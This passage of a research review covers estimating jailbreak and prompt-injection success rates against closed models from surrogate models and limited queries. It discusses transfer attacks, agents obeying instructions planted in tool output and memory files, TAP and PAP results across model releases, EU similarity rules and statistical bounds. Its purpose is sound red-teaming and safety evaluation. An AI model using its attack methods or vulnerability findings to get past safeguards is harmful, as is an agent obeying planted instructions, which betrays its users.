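A static test can also understate the risk because its attack method is weak, as a test using M-Attack did for GPT-5.4. A stronger method will reduce that error but may still fail against a defence it wasn't built to overcome.

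### Defended and undefended surrogates

Researchers usually build transfer attacks on ordinary models, even when the target has a defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether this makes defended models look safer than they are. They used nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some of which had undergone adversarial training or had other defences. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates on average. For the defended surrogate, it uses the classifier with the median robustness among those available:

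| Images | Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks did more damage when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. A mismatch in either direction understated the risk.

A real attacker would choose the best combination of attack and surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the attacker tries to maximise errors, the defender tries to minimise them, and neither knows the other's choice. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate of defended targets. Letting the attacker also use a defended surrogate raised this to 17.19 points (3.73 times as much). On ImageNet, the expected damage rose from 3.67 to 7.89 points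 (2.15 times as much).

These relative errors are large, but the defended models still got most images right. The figures also come from image classifiers, where "defended" usually means trained to resist small changes to images. Safety training in a chatbot is a different kind of defence, so the factors of 3.73 and 2.15 shouldn't be used to correct jailbreak results.

The results for undefended targets seem to conflict with the large advantage that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found for an adversarially trained surrogate. But that advantage depended on fairly large changes to each image, larger than Fenaux and colleagues allowed. The two studies also used different surrogates and attacks. So whether a defended surrogate helps depends on more than the target.

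Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended CIFAR-10 classifiers as surrogates, from the least to the most robust, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of attacks built on it. A tester who doesn't know whether a closed classifier has a defence should therefore try at least one defended and one undefended surrogate, but needn't search for the most robust model available.

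### Tools, memory and skills

A bare model used as a surrogate can miss attacks that work on an agent, even when both have the same weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B as a bare model and as an agent. The agent version was a sales assistant for online shops, made up of six cooperating agents that could run code, search the web and use stored information. The researchers chose 38 harmful requests that the bare model refused when asked directly, and got it to comply with 15 after up to four rounds of rewriting the requests.

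The researchers then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the agent's work. The prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average when they appeared as messages from the user, and 40% when they appeared as output from a tool. The rate at individual points ranged from 13% to 87%. All 15 prompts had worked on the bare model, but their success rate might have dropped by a similar amount if the researchers had rerun them on it. The lower rates therefore don't establish that the bare model overstated the risk.

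More importantly, some requests that had failed on the bare model succeeded against the agent. Wicaksono and colleagues rewrote 15 of the 23 failed requests again, this time using the agent's responses. These attacks succeeded 46% of the time at points where the agent was using a tool and 37% of the time elsewhere. An auditor who tested only the bare model would have recorded all 15 as failures.

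Some of these successes may be due to the number of attempts rather than the agent's setting. The researchers allowed five rounds of rewriting for the agent and four for the bare model, and they attacked the agent at many different points. The successful prompts were also 50% to 80% less effective when the researchers inserted them again. A fair comparison would make as many attempts on the bare model as on the agent.

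Other tests have found that putting a model in an agent has a larger effect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as an agent that controlled a web browser. The 74% rate was for direct requests, and combining several attacks raised it to 100%.

Some attacks have no equivalent on a bare model. For example, an attacker can plant instructions in the files an agent uses as memory, and the agent may follow them later. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested this by planting a recommendation for a payment card, and GPT-5.5 recommended that card in all ten trials. In another test, a planted note told the agent to install software. GPT-5.2 treated the instruction as legitimate but never ran the command, so the attack's success rate was 0%. A tester who looked only at the model's written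 response might have counted the attack as a success, so a surrogate needs the ability to act as well as memory.

The surrogate may also be unable to process a type of input that the target can, such as images. Dziemian and colleagues found that every model except Claude Opus 4.5 was easier to attack when using tools than when writing code or operating a computer. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded most often when it was operating a computer, at 1.1% of attempts compared with 0.6% for tool use. The computer-use tests required a model that could process images, so a tester with a text-only surrogate would have missed the setting in which Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable.

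Greater ability can also make a target more vulnerable. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), larger models resisted openly malicious instructions in tool output better than smaller ones did, but were more likely to obey instructions that resembled a user's ordinary request. The study attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions.

PHANTOM has an example of a surrogate that may have been too weak for an attack to work. The CSDJ attack succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts on LLaVA-1.6 13B, an older open model, but in 66% to 83% on the six closed models. LLaVA was vulnerable to the other two attack families that put text in images, so it could evidently read such text, but perhaps it couldn't combine the parts of a request scattered among a dozen pictures.

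Translation had a similar effect. When Gallivanone and colleagues translated attacks into Farsi, the success rate fell from 60.4% to 10.3% on DeepSeek-VL2 but rose from 45.7% to 53.3% on Gemma. They suggest that DeepSeek-VL2 either understood Farsi poorly or tended to refuse unfamiliar input. A tester could distinguish these explanations by giving the model harmless tasks in Farsi. If it failed them, its resistance to the attacks would be weak evidence of how a target that understood Farsi would respond.

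### How to check for each error

Several of these errors can occur in the same test and may partly cancel out. The checks below help find each one separately. Some require access to the target, while others need only a better set of surrogates.

| Cause | Usual direction of the error | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is weaker than the target | Overstates the success rate, though not for every attack | Try the same sample of attacks on the target, or on a more robust open model |
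| The target has safeguards outside the model | Overstates | Send the attacks through the full product and record which part stops each one |
| The target returns blocked or empty responses | Overstates the model's vulnerability if the tester counts them as refusals | Count them separately, and repeat the attacks through another interface |
| The developer has fixed the flaw | Overstates the danger of the known attack | Rerun the original attack on the current version, then try variations |
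| The tester uses only static attacks | Understates | Revise the attacks in response to the target or a copy of its defence |
| The tester uses too few surrogates | Understates | Add surrogates and see whether the success rate on the target keeps rising |
| Only one of the two models is defended | Understates | Build attacks on both defended and undefended surrogates |
| Only the target has tools or memory | Understates | Put the surrogate in an agent with similar tools and memory, and attack it there |
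| The surrogate lacks a skill that the attack requires | Understates | Give the surrogate a harmless task that requires the same skill |

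## Can an earlier or smaller model from the same developer stand in for the target?

A model from the target's own developer is the surrogate most likely to share the target's weaknesses, because developers tend to reuse training data, architecture and safety training from one release to the next. The developer's smaller models are also cheaper to query. The evidence supports using such a model to find attacks worth trying on the target, but it gives much less support for using it to estimate how often the target fails.

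### Attacks that spread within a family

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, running on 22 models, to break their rules in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The researchers then tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on the others. Attacks transferred at high rates between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models from one developer share weaknesses.

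A high rate between two relatives could also have a simpler cause. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models, transferred well in general. To separate the two explanations, one can calculate the rate that the strength of the attacks and the weakness of the target would produce by themselves:

expected rate = source's average × target's average / overall average.

Suppose attacks from an older model work 45% of the time across all other models, attacks from other models work 20% of the time on the newer one, and the average over all pairs is 30%. The expected rate from the older model to the newer one is then 45 × 20 / 30 = 30%. A measured rate well above that, such as 50%, would suggest a weakness particular to the family. The researchers base their family finding on unadjusted rates, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

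One reusable attack, which needs only a single message, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Either Flash model would have given a fair estimate for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. But this is one attack, chosen because it works widely, and the Gemini models may simply have been easier to attack.

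The researchers later tried a selection of the competition's attacks on 19 models, including o4-mini and others that had not been in the competition, and found a counterexample. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are small reasoning models with similar capabilities, but they differed substantially in robustness. A tester who used the attack success rate on one to estimate the rate on the other would have been badly wrong.

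### Open models paired with closed ones

Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, studied an attacker who sends a harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to comply. For closed targets, they paired each model with an open one that they expected to resemble it. They trained a program to alter images so that the open model would comply with AdvBench requests, then used the altered images on its closed partner:

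| Open surrogate | Closed target | Same developer | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | Yes | 61.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | GPT-4o | No | 55.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | Yes | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 46.1% |

Xiang and colleagues report that these pairings did better than random ones, but they don't give the rates for the random pairings, so the advantage could be large or tiny. The one pair from different developers had the second-highest success rate, but this doesn't prove that family is irrelevant, because GPT-4o may have been easier to attack than the other targets. Xiang and colleagues also don't give the success rate for the same requests without an attack. For UltraBreak, that comparison showed that the images had almost no effect on GPT-5.

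Their experiments on open models allow a better test. They report how often each model in a group complied and how often at least one did, so we can calculate the overlap. In one experiment, LLaVA-1.6 7B complied with 36.5% of requests, the 13B version with 15.3%, and at least one of the two with 40.4%. Both therefore complied with 36.5 + 15.3 − 40.4 = 11.4% of requests. A tester who used the smaller model as a surrogate for the larger would have overstated the larger model's compliance rate more than twofold. She would also have missed about a quarter of the requests the larger model complied with, since 11.4 is about 75% of 15.3.

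To compare this overlap with that of unrelated models, one has to allow for chance:

adjusted overlap = (both − expected) / (maximum − expected).

Here "expected" is the product of the two success rates and "maximum" is the smaller of them. The result is 0 if the overlap is no greater than expected by chance, and 1 if every request that breaks the more robust model also breaks the other. For the two LLaVA models it is (11.4 − 5.6)/(15.3 − 5.6), or 0.60. For six pairs of models from different families, the values range from 0.22 to 0.67 in Xiang and colleagues' results, so the LLaVA siblings were no more alike than the most similar unrelated pairs. The LLaVA estimate is rough because the published percentages fit a test set of 104 requests, which would mean that only about 12 requests broke both models.

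Text attacks give more support to the idea that models in the same family share weaknesses. With GCG, 75.0% of requests succeeded on at least one of four models from different families, compared with the 81.5% expected if the models' failures were independent. For four Llama models, the figure was 39.3%, far below the 56.6% expected under independence, so the Llama models tended to fail on the same requests.

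GCG's success rate still differed widely between Llama versions, at 2.0% of requests on Llama 2 7B, 18.2% on Llama 3 8B and 28.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Using Llama 2 to estimate the vulnerability of Llama 3.1 would have understated it by a factor of 14. In all these experiments on open models, Xiang and colleagues built attacks for each model separately, so the overlaps show which requests are dangerous on both models, not whether the same attack works on both.

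### Three releases from Anthropic

Closed models can change just as much between releases. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, on 7,826 harmful requests with each of two attack methods, for a total of 15,652 attempts per target. In TAP, an attacker model writes many versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest in response to the target's answers. In PAP, the attacker model rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.

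An automated scorer picked out apparent successes, and five models from five companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) then judged them. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. Gemini was by far the strictest, confirming 20.0% of the cases it judged, while the others confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Gemini could not reject a result by itself, since the other four votes were enough.

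| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got a non-empty reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success among non-empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP success among non-empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Attacks succeeded half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. An auditor would therefore have overestimated Fable 5's vulnerability by testing Opus 4.8 in its place, and underestimated Fable 5.1's by testing Fable 5.

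Empty replies explain part of this. The overall success rate is the share of attempts that get a non-empty reply multiplied by the success rate among those replies. Under TAP, the figures imply that Opus 4.8 replied to about 84% of attempts and Fable 5 to about 52%. TAP succeeded about equally often among the two models' replies, so Fable 5's lower overall rate came almost entirely from its empty replies. Under PAP, the differences remain when empty replies are excluded. Fable 5.1 was 18 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 over all attempts and 14 times as vulnerable among non-empty replies.

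The rate among non-empty replies measures the model's own resistance better than the overall rate does, but imperfectly. Written refusals count as replies, and each model left different prompts unanswered, so the models' rates cover different sets of prompts.

A change of attacker also weakens the comparison with Fable 5.1. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B, and Fable 5.1 some months later with the newer Qwen3.8-27B, in both cases using versions without safeguards. He argues that a better attacker should have raised success about equally for both methods and should not have made any category safer, whereas TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. But PAP gets one chance and no feedback, so the attacker's writing skill may matter more in PAP than in TAP, which can correct a poor first prompt. Franco considers only the direction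 of the change defensible, not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he hasn't done that.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the two models have very different weaknesses. On cybersecurity requests, the success rate across both methods fell from 9.24% on Opus 4.8 to 0.28% on Fable 5. Among narrower categories, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on developing software exploits (21.9%), where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation (21.7%), and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%).

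The Spearman correlation between models' rankings of the ten harm categories by success rate is about 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, 0.36 for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 0.14 for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. With ten categories, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to stand out clearly from chance. A tester who used the previous release to decide which categories to test first would have done little better than by picking at random.

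### How related models can share attacks but not rates

The results of the competition and the Italian study are compatible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks work on an old model, and retraining stops 90 of them without introducing any new weakness. Every attack that works on the new model also works on the old one, so testing the old model would find all of the new one's flaws. But the success rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, and if the original 100 attacks covered many kinds of harm and the remaining ten all concern fraud, the harm profile has changed too.

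Franco's results partly fit this picture because the attack methods kept their order, with TAP beating PAP on all three models. On Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, he also tried fixed disguises such as encoding the request, which succeeded at most 0.17% of the time. A tester could therefore have learned from Opus 4.8 to focus on TAP rather than ciphers, but not how well PAP would work on Fable 5.1. Even the order of methods can change, as it did in PHANTOM, where MML was far less effective on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6.

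The kind of attack may also matter. The competition largely concerned agents that confuse instructions with data, a weakness that comes from the basic design of language models and is hard to remove between releases. By contrast, refusals of particular harmful requests depend on training examples and filters, which a developer can change in weeks. If this is right, a related model should predict the target's vulnerability to prompt injection better than its vulnerability to jailbreaks, but no study has yet compared the two on the same related models.

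### The EU's rule on similar models

European regulation relies on inferences of this kind. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chapter on the most advanced models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

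*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little work left to do specifically on those two.

A developer decides similarity separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons. A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

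1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

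The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement error, but the code sets no numerical minimum for that margin. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the developer has lighter duties to publish, update reports and give outside evaluators access. The developer must still justify the similarity claim to the EU's AI Office, and the model's safeguards must still withstand jailbreaks.

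How well the rule fits the evidence depends on why the reference model was acceptable. If the reference can't give useful help with a biological weapon even without safeguards, a model with lower scores probably can't either, so jailbreaking it hardly matters and the benchmark condition is a sensible test. But if the reference can give that help and is acceptable only because its safeguards hold, lower benchmark scores are weak evidence about whether the other model's safeguards will hold too. Capability had little relation to robustness in the competition. The smaller LLaVA-1.6 model complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as the larger one.

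The condition on known differences is meant to cover safeguards, but it depends on what the developer has looked for. Suppose Anthropic had wanted to treat Fable 5.1 as similar to Fable 5. Much higher benchmark scores would have disqualified Fable 5.1. If the scores had been close, a developer that hadn't tried one-shot persuasion would have known of no relevant difference, even though PAP's success rate had risen from 0.42% to 7.63%. Samwald and colleagues require developers to test safeguards under attack when a finding of acceptable risk depends on them, which should reveal such a change if the attacks are good enough. But the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have tried an attack that the developer overlooked.

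Deciding risk by risk is a strength of the rule, because the change in vulnerability between models varied widely by harm category in Franco's study. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.8 on average but much less vulnerable on cybersecurity, which a single overall score would not have shown.

The rule for choosing a reference model is weaker. Normally the model must have passed a full risk assessment, but a model already on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 can serve without this assessment if the developer has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Participants in the 2025 competition, which ended three months before that date, had broken every model they attacked in every scenario. Those scenarios mostly involved lesser harms than the code's systemic risks, so the results don't disqualify the models as references,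 but being "similarly safe" to such a model can't mean being robust. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years. The Commission could reconsider this exception during such a review.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or apply the full rules to the model that relied on it. The evidence on shared attacks is a reason to move faster. An attack that breaks the reference has a good chance of breaking a close relative, and the developer has access to both models, so it should try the attack on the relative at once.

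## How far can a few queries to the target correct the estimate?

A tester who can send the target a few hundred random attacks can estimate its attack success rate (ASR) directly, and surrogate results can make that estimate somewhat more precise. Without any queries to the target, she usually can't bound the ASR at all. For any fixed set of attacks,

target's ASR = surrogate's ASR − share that work only on the surrogate + share that work only on the target.

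Suppose, in another invented example, that 31% of attacks work on the surrogate, 12% on the target and 10% on both. Then 21% work only on the surrogate, and 2%, the missed attacks, work only on the target. The target's rate is the surrogate's rate minus the first group plus the second, or 31% − 21% + 2% = 12%.

If the tester has tried nothing on the target, she knows only that 31% of the attacks worked on the surrogate, and the target's ASR could be anything from 0 to 100%. If she replays all of those successful attacks on the target, she learns that 10% of the full set work on both models. The target's ASR must then be between 10% and 79%, because any of the 69% that failed on the surrogate might still work on the target. To narrow that range, she has to try some of the attacks that failed on the surrogate or prove a limit on how much the two models differ.

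### Combining target and surrogate results

Suppose she tries 200 random attacks on both models and thousands more on the surrogate alone. Of the 200, 14% work on the target and 35% on the surrogate. The surrogate's rate over the thousands of other attacks is only 31%, so her sample probably contains more strong attacks than usual, and 14% is probably a little too high. The regression estimator corrects for this:

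estimate = target's rate in the sample − *β* × (surrogate's rate in the sample − surrogate's rate overall).

Here *β* is the success rate on the target of attacks that work on the surrogate, minus the success rate on the target of attacks that fail on the surrogate. In the example, 10 of every 31 attacks that work on the surrogate also work on the target (32%), compared with 2 of every 69 that fail on the surrogate (3%), so *β* is about 0.29. The corrected estimate is 14 − 0.29 × 4, or 12.8%.

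Statisticians call the surrogate's result a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used the method to test self-driving cars and robots, with a simulator as the surrogate. If the tester chooses the best *β*, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (*V*/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)),

where *n* is the number of attacks tried on both models, *k* is the number tried only on the surrogate, *V* is the variance of a single result on the target, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' results. As *k* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 − *ρ*².

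The correlation in the example is 0.42, so even unlimited surrogate tests would reduce the variance by only 17.5%. With that reduction, the tester could use 165 target queries and get the same precision as 200 target queries alone. To halve the number of target queries, she would need a correlation of about 0.71, even with unlimited surrogate tests. With 1,000 extra surrogate tests and the example's correlation, the variance falls by 14.6%.

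The same idea appears in machine learning as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines a few hard-to-get measurements with many predictions that are easier to get. Here the predictions are the surrogate's results. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), treating the predictions as correct gave a confidence interval that missed the true value. PPI avoids this by using the measurements to estimate the predictions' average error and correct for it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased for any weight on the predictions that is fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. A poor surrogate therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

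The original PPI sets *β* to 1, which makes it the simple difference estimator from survey statistics. In the example, that gives 14 − 4, or 10%. This estimate's variance is 84% higher than if the tester had ignored the surrogate, because it gives full weight to the many attacks that work only on the surrogate. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing *β* from the data, which gives the regression estimator.

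When the tester chooses the weight from a small sample, the combined estimate can be worse than one from the target data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the guarantee against this holds only for large samples. If the results follow a normal distribution, the surrogate helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). At a correlation of 0.42, eight target queries are enough. At 0.1, the tester needs more than 102, and the surrogate can never reduce the variance by more than 1%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because attack results are successes or failures. With eight queries and a 12% ASR, the tester would expect to see about one success, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

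Mani and colleagues also found that using the same data both to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The tester can avoid this by splitting her sample in two, applying the weight chosen on each half to the other half, and averaging the two estimates.

### How closely the surrogate must match the target

A surrogate that is much more vulnerable than the target can't reach a correlation of 0.71, even if it misses nothing. If all the attacks that work on the target in the example also worked on the surrogate, the correlation would still be only 0.55, because so many other attacks would work on the surrogate alone. When the surrogate is the more vulnerable model, the highest possible correlation is

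√[*T*(1 − *S*) / (*S*(1 − *T*))],

where *T* is the target's ASR and *S* is the surrogate's. For a target with an ASR of 12%, a correlation of 0.71 is possible only if the surrogate's ASR is below about 21%. The tester might do better with a graded result, such as the share of ten responses that are harmful, than with a single success or failure.

Luo and colleagues' results show that the number of target tests a surrogate can save depends heavily on how well the two correlate. In one driving experiment, a less realistic simulation had a correlation of 0.79 with a more realistic one. With 1,669 extra tests in the less realistic simulation, 350 realistic tests gave the same precision as 715 without the extra tests. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real performance was only 0.07, and using the simulator did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

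The researchers then trained a small network to predict the robot's real performance from its simulated performance and commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. But training the network used 50 of the 200 real tests, so the variance fell by only about 6% overall. An auditor could similarly combine results from several surrogates with information about each attack, such as its method and topic. She would have to use some target queries to learn how to combine them, unless she already had suitable data from other models.

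The method estimates an average, and its variance formula assumes that both sets of tests are random samples from the same collection of attacks. If the tester sends the target only the attacks that look most promising, the formula no longer applies.

### Choosing which attacks to send

The tester can deliberately send more of the attacks that worked on the surrogate if she corrects for the oversampling afterwards. In the example, about a third of these attacks also work on the target, while attacks that failed on the surrogate almost always fail on the target too. The outcome is more uncertain for the first group, so each query there provides more information. A random sample of 200 attacks would include only about 62 from that group, but the best split is about 111 that worked on the surrogate and 89 that failed.

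Suppose 36 of the 111 and 3 of the 89 succeed on the target. The raw success rate is 39 out of 200, or 19.5%, which is far too high because attacks that succeeded on the surrogate make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives 0.31 × 36/111 + 0.69 × 3/89, or 12.4%. The variance of this estimate is about 36% lower than for a random sample without a surrogate, roughly twice the reduction from the regression estimator. To choose the best split, the tester needs a rough estimate of each group's success rate, perhaps from a small pilot test. She also has to keep sending some attacks that failed on the surrogate, since only those can reveal attacks that the surrogate missed.

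Active testing applies this principle to each test item. A surrogate estimates how informative each item will be, the tester samples the informative ones more often, and a correction keeps the estimate unbiased. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate how well language models performed on tasks such as recognising hate speech. Active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion.

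Berrada and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of correct answers that people must supply, but they also describe a version that reduces the number of queries to the target. The choice of surrogate depends on what it has to predict. *Active Testing* (2021), an earlier paper on the method, uses the surrogate to predict the correct answers, so it recommends one that makes different mistakes from the target. An auditor wants a surrogate that fails on the same attacks as the target, because she uses it to predict the target's failures.

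If the auditor wants to find flaws instead of estimating how common they are, she can focus her queries on attacks she expects to succeed. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, start with a few target tests and use the results to correct the surrogate's predictions for similar situations. They then test the target where they expect it to fail, favouring situations unlike those already tested, and update the predictions after each round. On driving and robotics tasks, this found up to twice as many failures as random sampling or other active methods. The study didn't test jailbreaks, but the approach would suit an auditor who finds that many attacks that work on the surrogate fail on the target. Because the tests are chosen to find failures, the failure rate among them is not an estimate of the target's overall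 failure rate.

### Predicting the rate from other models

A tester with results for many other models can use them all to predict the target's ASR. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* tests this on 79 models, using a fixed collection of 2,622 prompts. The researchers send every model the same few prompts, called probes, and convert the answers into vectors. They place models with similar vectors close together on a map, then predict a new model's ASR from the known ASRs of models near it. Unlike Angell and colleagues' measure of neighbour overlap, this method doesn't require access to internal representations.

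In each of 200 trials, the researchers used 50 models to predict the ASRs of the other 29. They combined the map with the share of the five probes that succeeded and with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that here estimates how effective each prompt is and how susceptible each model is. This combination had an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. Errors of this size are small enough to tell a very vulnerable model from a robust one, but too large to tell an ASR of 1% from one of 5%.

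The study also measured how well each method identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This score is high if a method flags most of the vulnerable models and few others. Random guessing would score about 0.25, and a perfect method would score 1. With 50 probes, the map combined with direct sampling scored 0.94, and the map alone scored 0.87.

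Adding the map to direct sampling reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five probes, but by only 0.3 points with 50. The map is therefore most useful to a tester who can send only a few queries.

Harmless probes worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester might get a rough estimate without sending any harmful requests. But these harmless probes came from a jailbreak collection and resembled the harmful ones in form or style, so everyday questions might not work as well. The prediction also rests on the assumption that models that give similar answers have similar safeguards, which may not be true of a distilled copy.

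In a second experiment, the researchers ran one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. So an auditor with an exact copy of a target's weights could still be badly wrong about its ASR if she didn't know the system prompt.

The study predicts the average ASR on its fixed collection of prompts, but not which prompts will work on a particular model or whether the model will resist an attack outside the collection. The choice of judge mattered here too. Searching for refusal phrases gave an average ASR of 51%, while a language model judging a sample of the same responses gave 23%, although the two judges ranked the models similarly. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) uses the same kind of map to predict scores on ordinary benchmarks, and also reports needing far fewer queries.

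### When no attack succeeds

A robust target may resist every attack in the sample, but its true ASR could still be above zero. If a random attack works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. So if 300 independent attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the ASR is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

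*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to published collections of harmful prompts. If all 520 AdvBench prompts fail, the upper limit on the ASR is 0.57%. But if the true ASR were 0.1%, all 520 would still fail 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight collections the paper reviewed had 2,100.

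These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Trying 30 requests ten times each gives 300 attempts, but if the result depends mostly on the request, the upper limit is closer to 10% than to 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns about this problem in AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero success. In one Anthropic result, for example, the total counted tasks, each of which allowed 30 attempts. The upper limit also rises if the judge misses successful attacks. If it recognises only 80% of them, a limit of 1% becomes 1.25%.

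The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the sample. In *For Research Purpose Only*, four existing methods each failed on all 50 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts each one's ASR on similar requests below about 6%. The study's own method reached 38%. The limits for the existing methods could still be correct, because they don't apply to the new method.

An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, so she can find attacks that a random sample would almost never include. Suppose 100 of a million possible prompts work. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of finding none, but an attacker who can tell when she is getting closer may find one quickly.

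Even without adapting, an attacker can try more times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a rate that 300 failures can barely rule out, 300 independent attempts give her a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A tester can partly address this by running an adaptive attack herself. If she runs an automated attacker independently on 300 random requests and it always fails, she can be 95% confident that it would succeed on less than about 1% of similar requests. But the result doesn't cover an attacker with a better method or more attempts. The same limitation applies in software testing, where *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that an attacker will find a flaw the tester missed. That estimate holds only if the attacker has neither more resources nor more efficient tools than the tester.

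### Guarantees that carry over to a compressed copy

A mathematical proof can rule out missed attacks if it bounds how much two models differ on every relevant input. Researchers have proved such bounds for compressed copies of image classifiers. Developers compress a network by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or by removing the least important ones (pruning).

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, start with a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which here means returning the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. If the network gives that answer for at least a share *p* of the noisy copies, with *p* above one half, no change to the image smaller than

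*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the final answer. Here *σ* is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability *p*.

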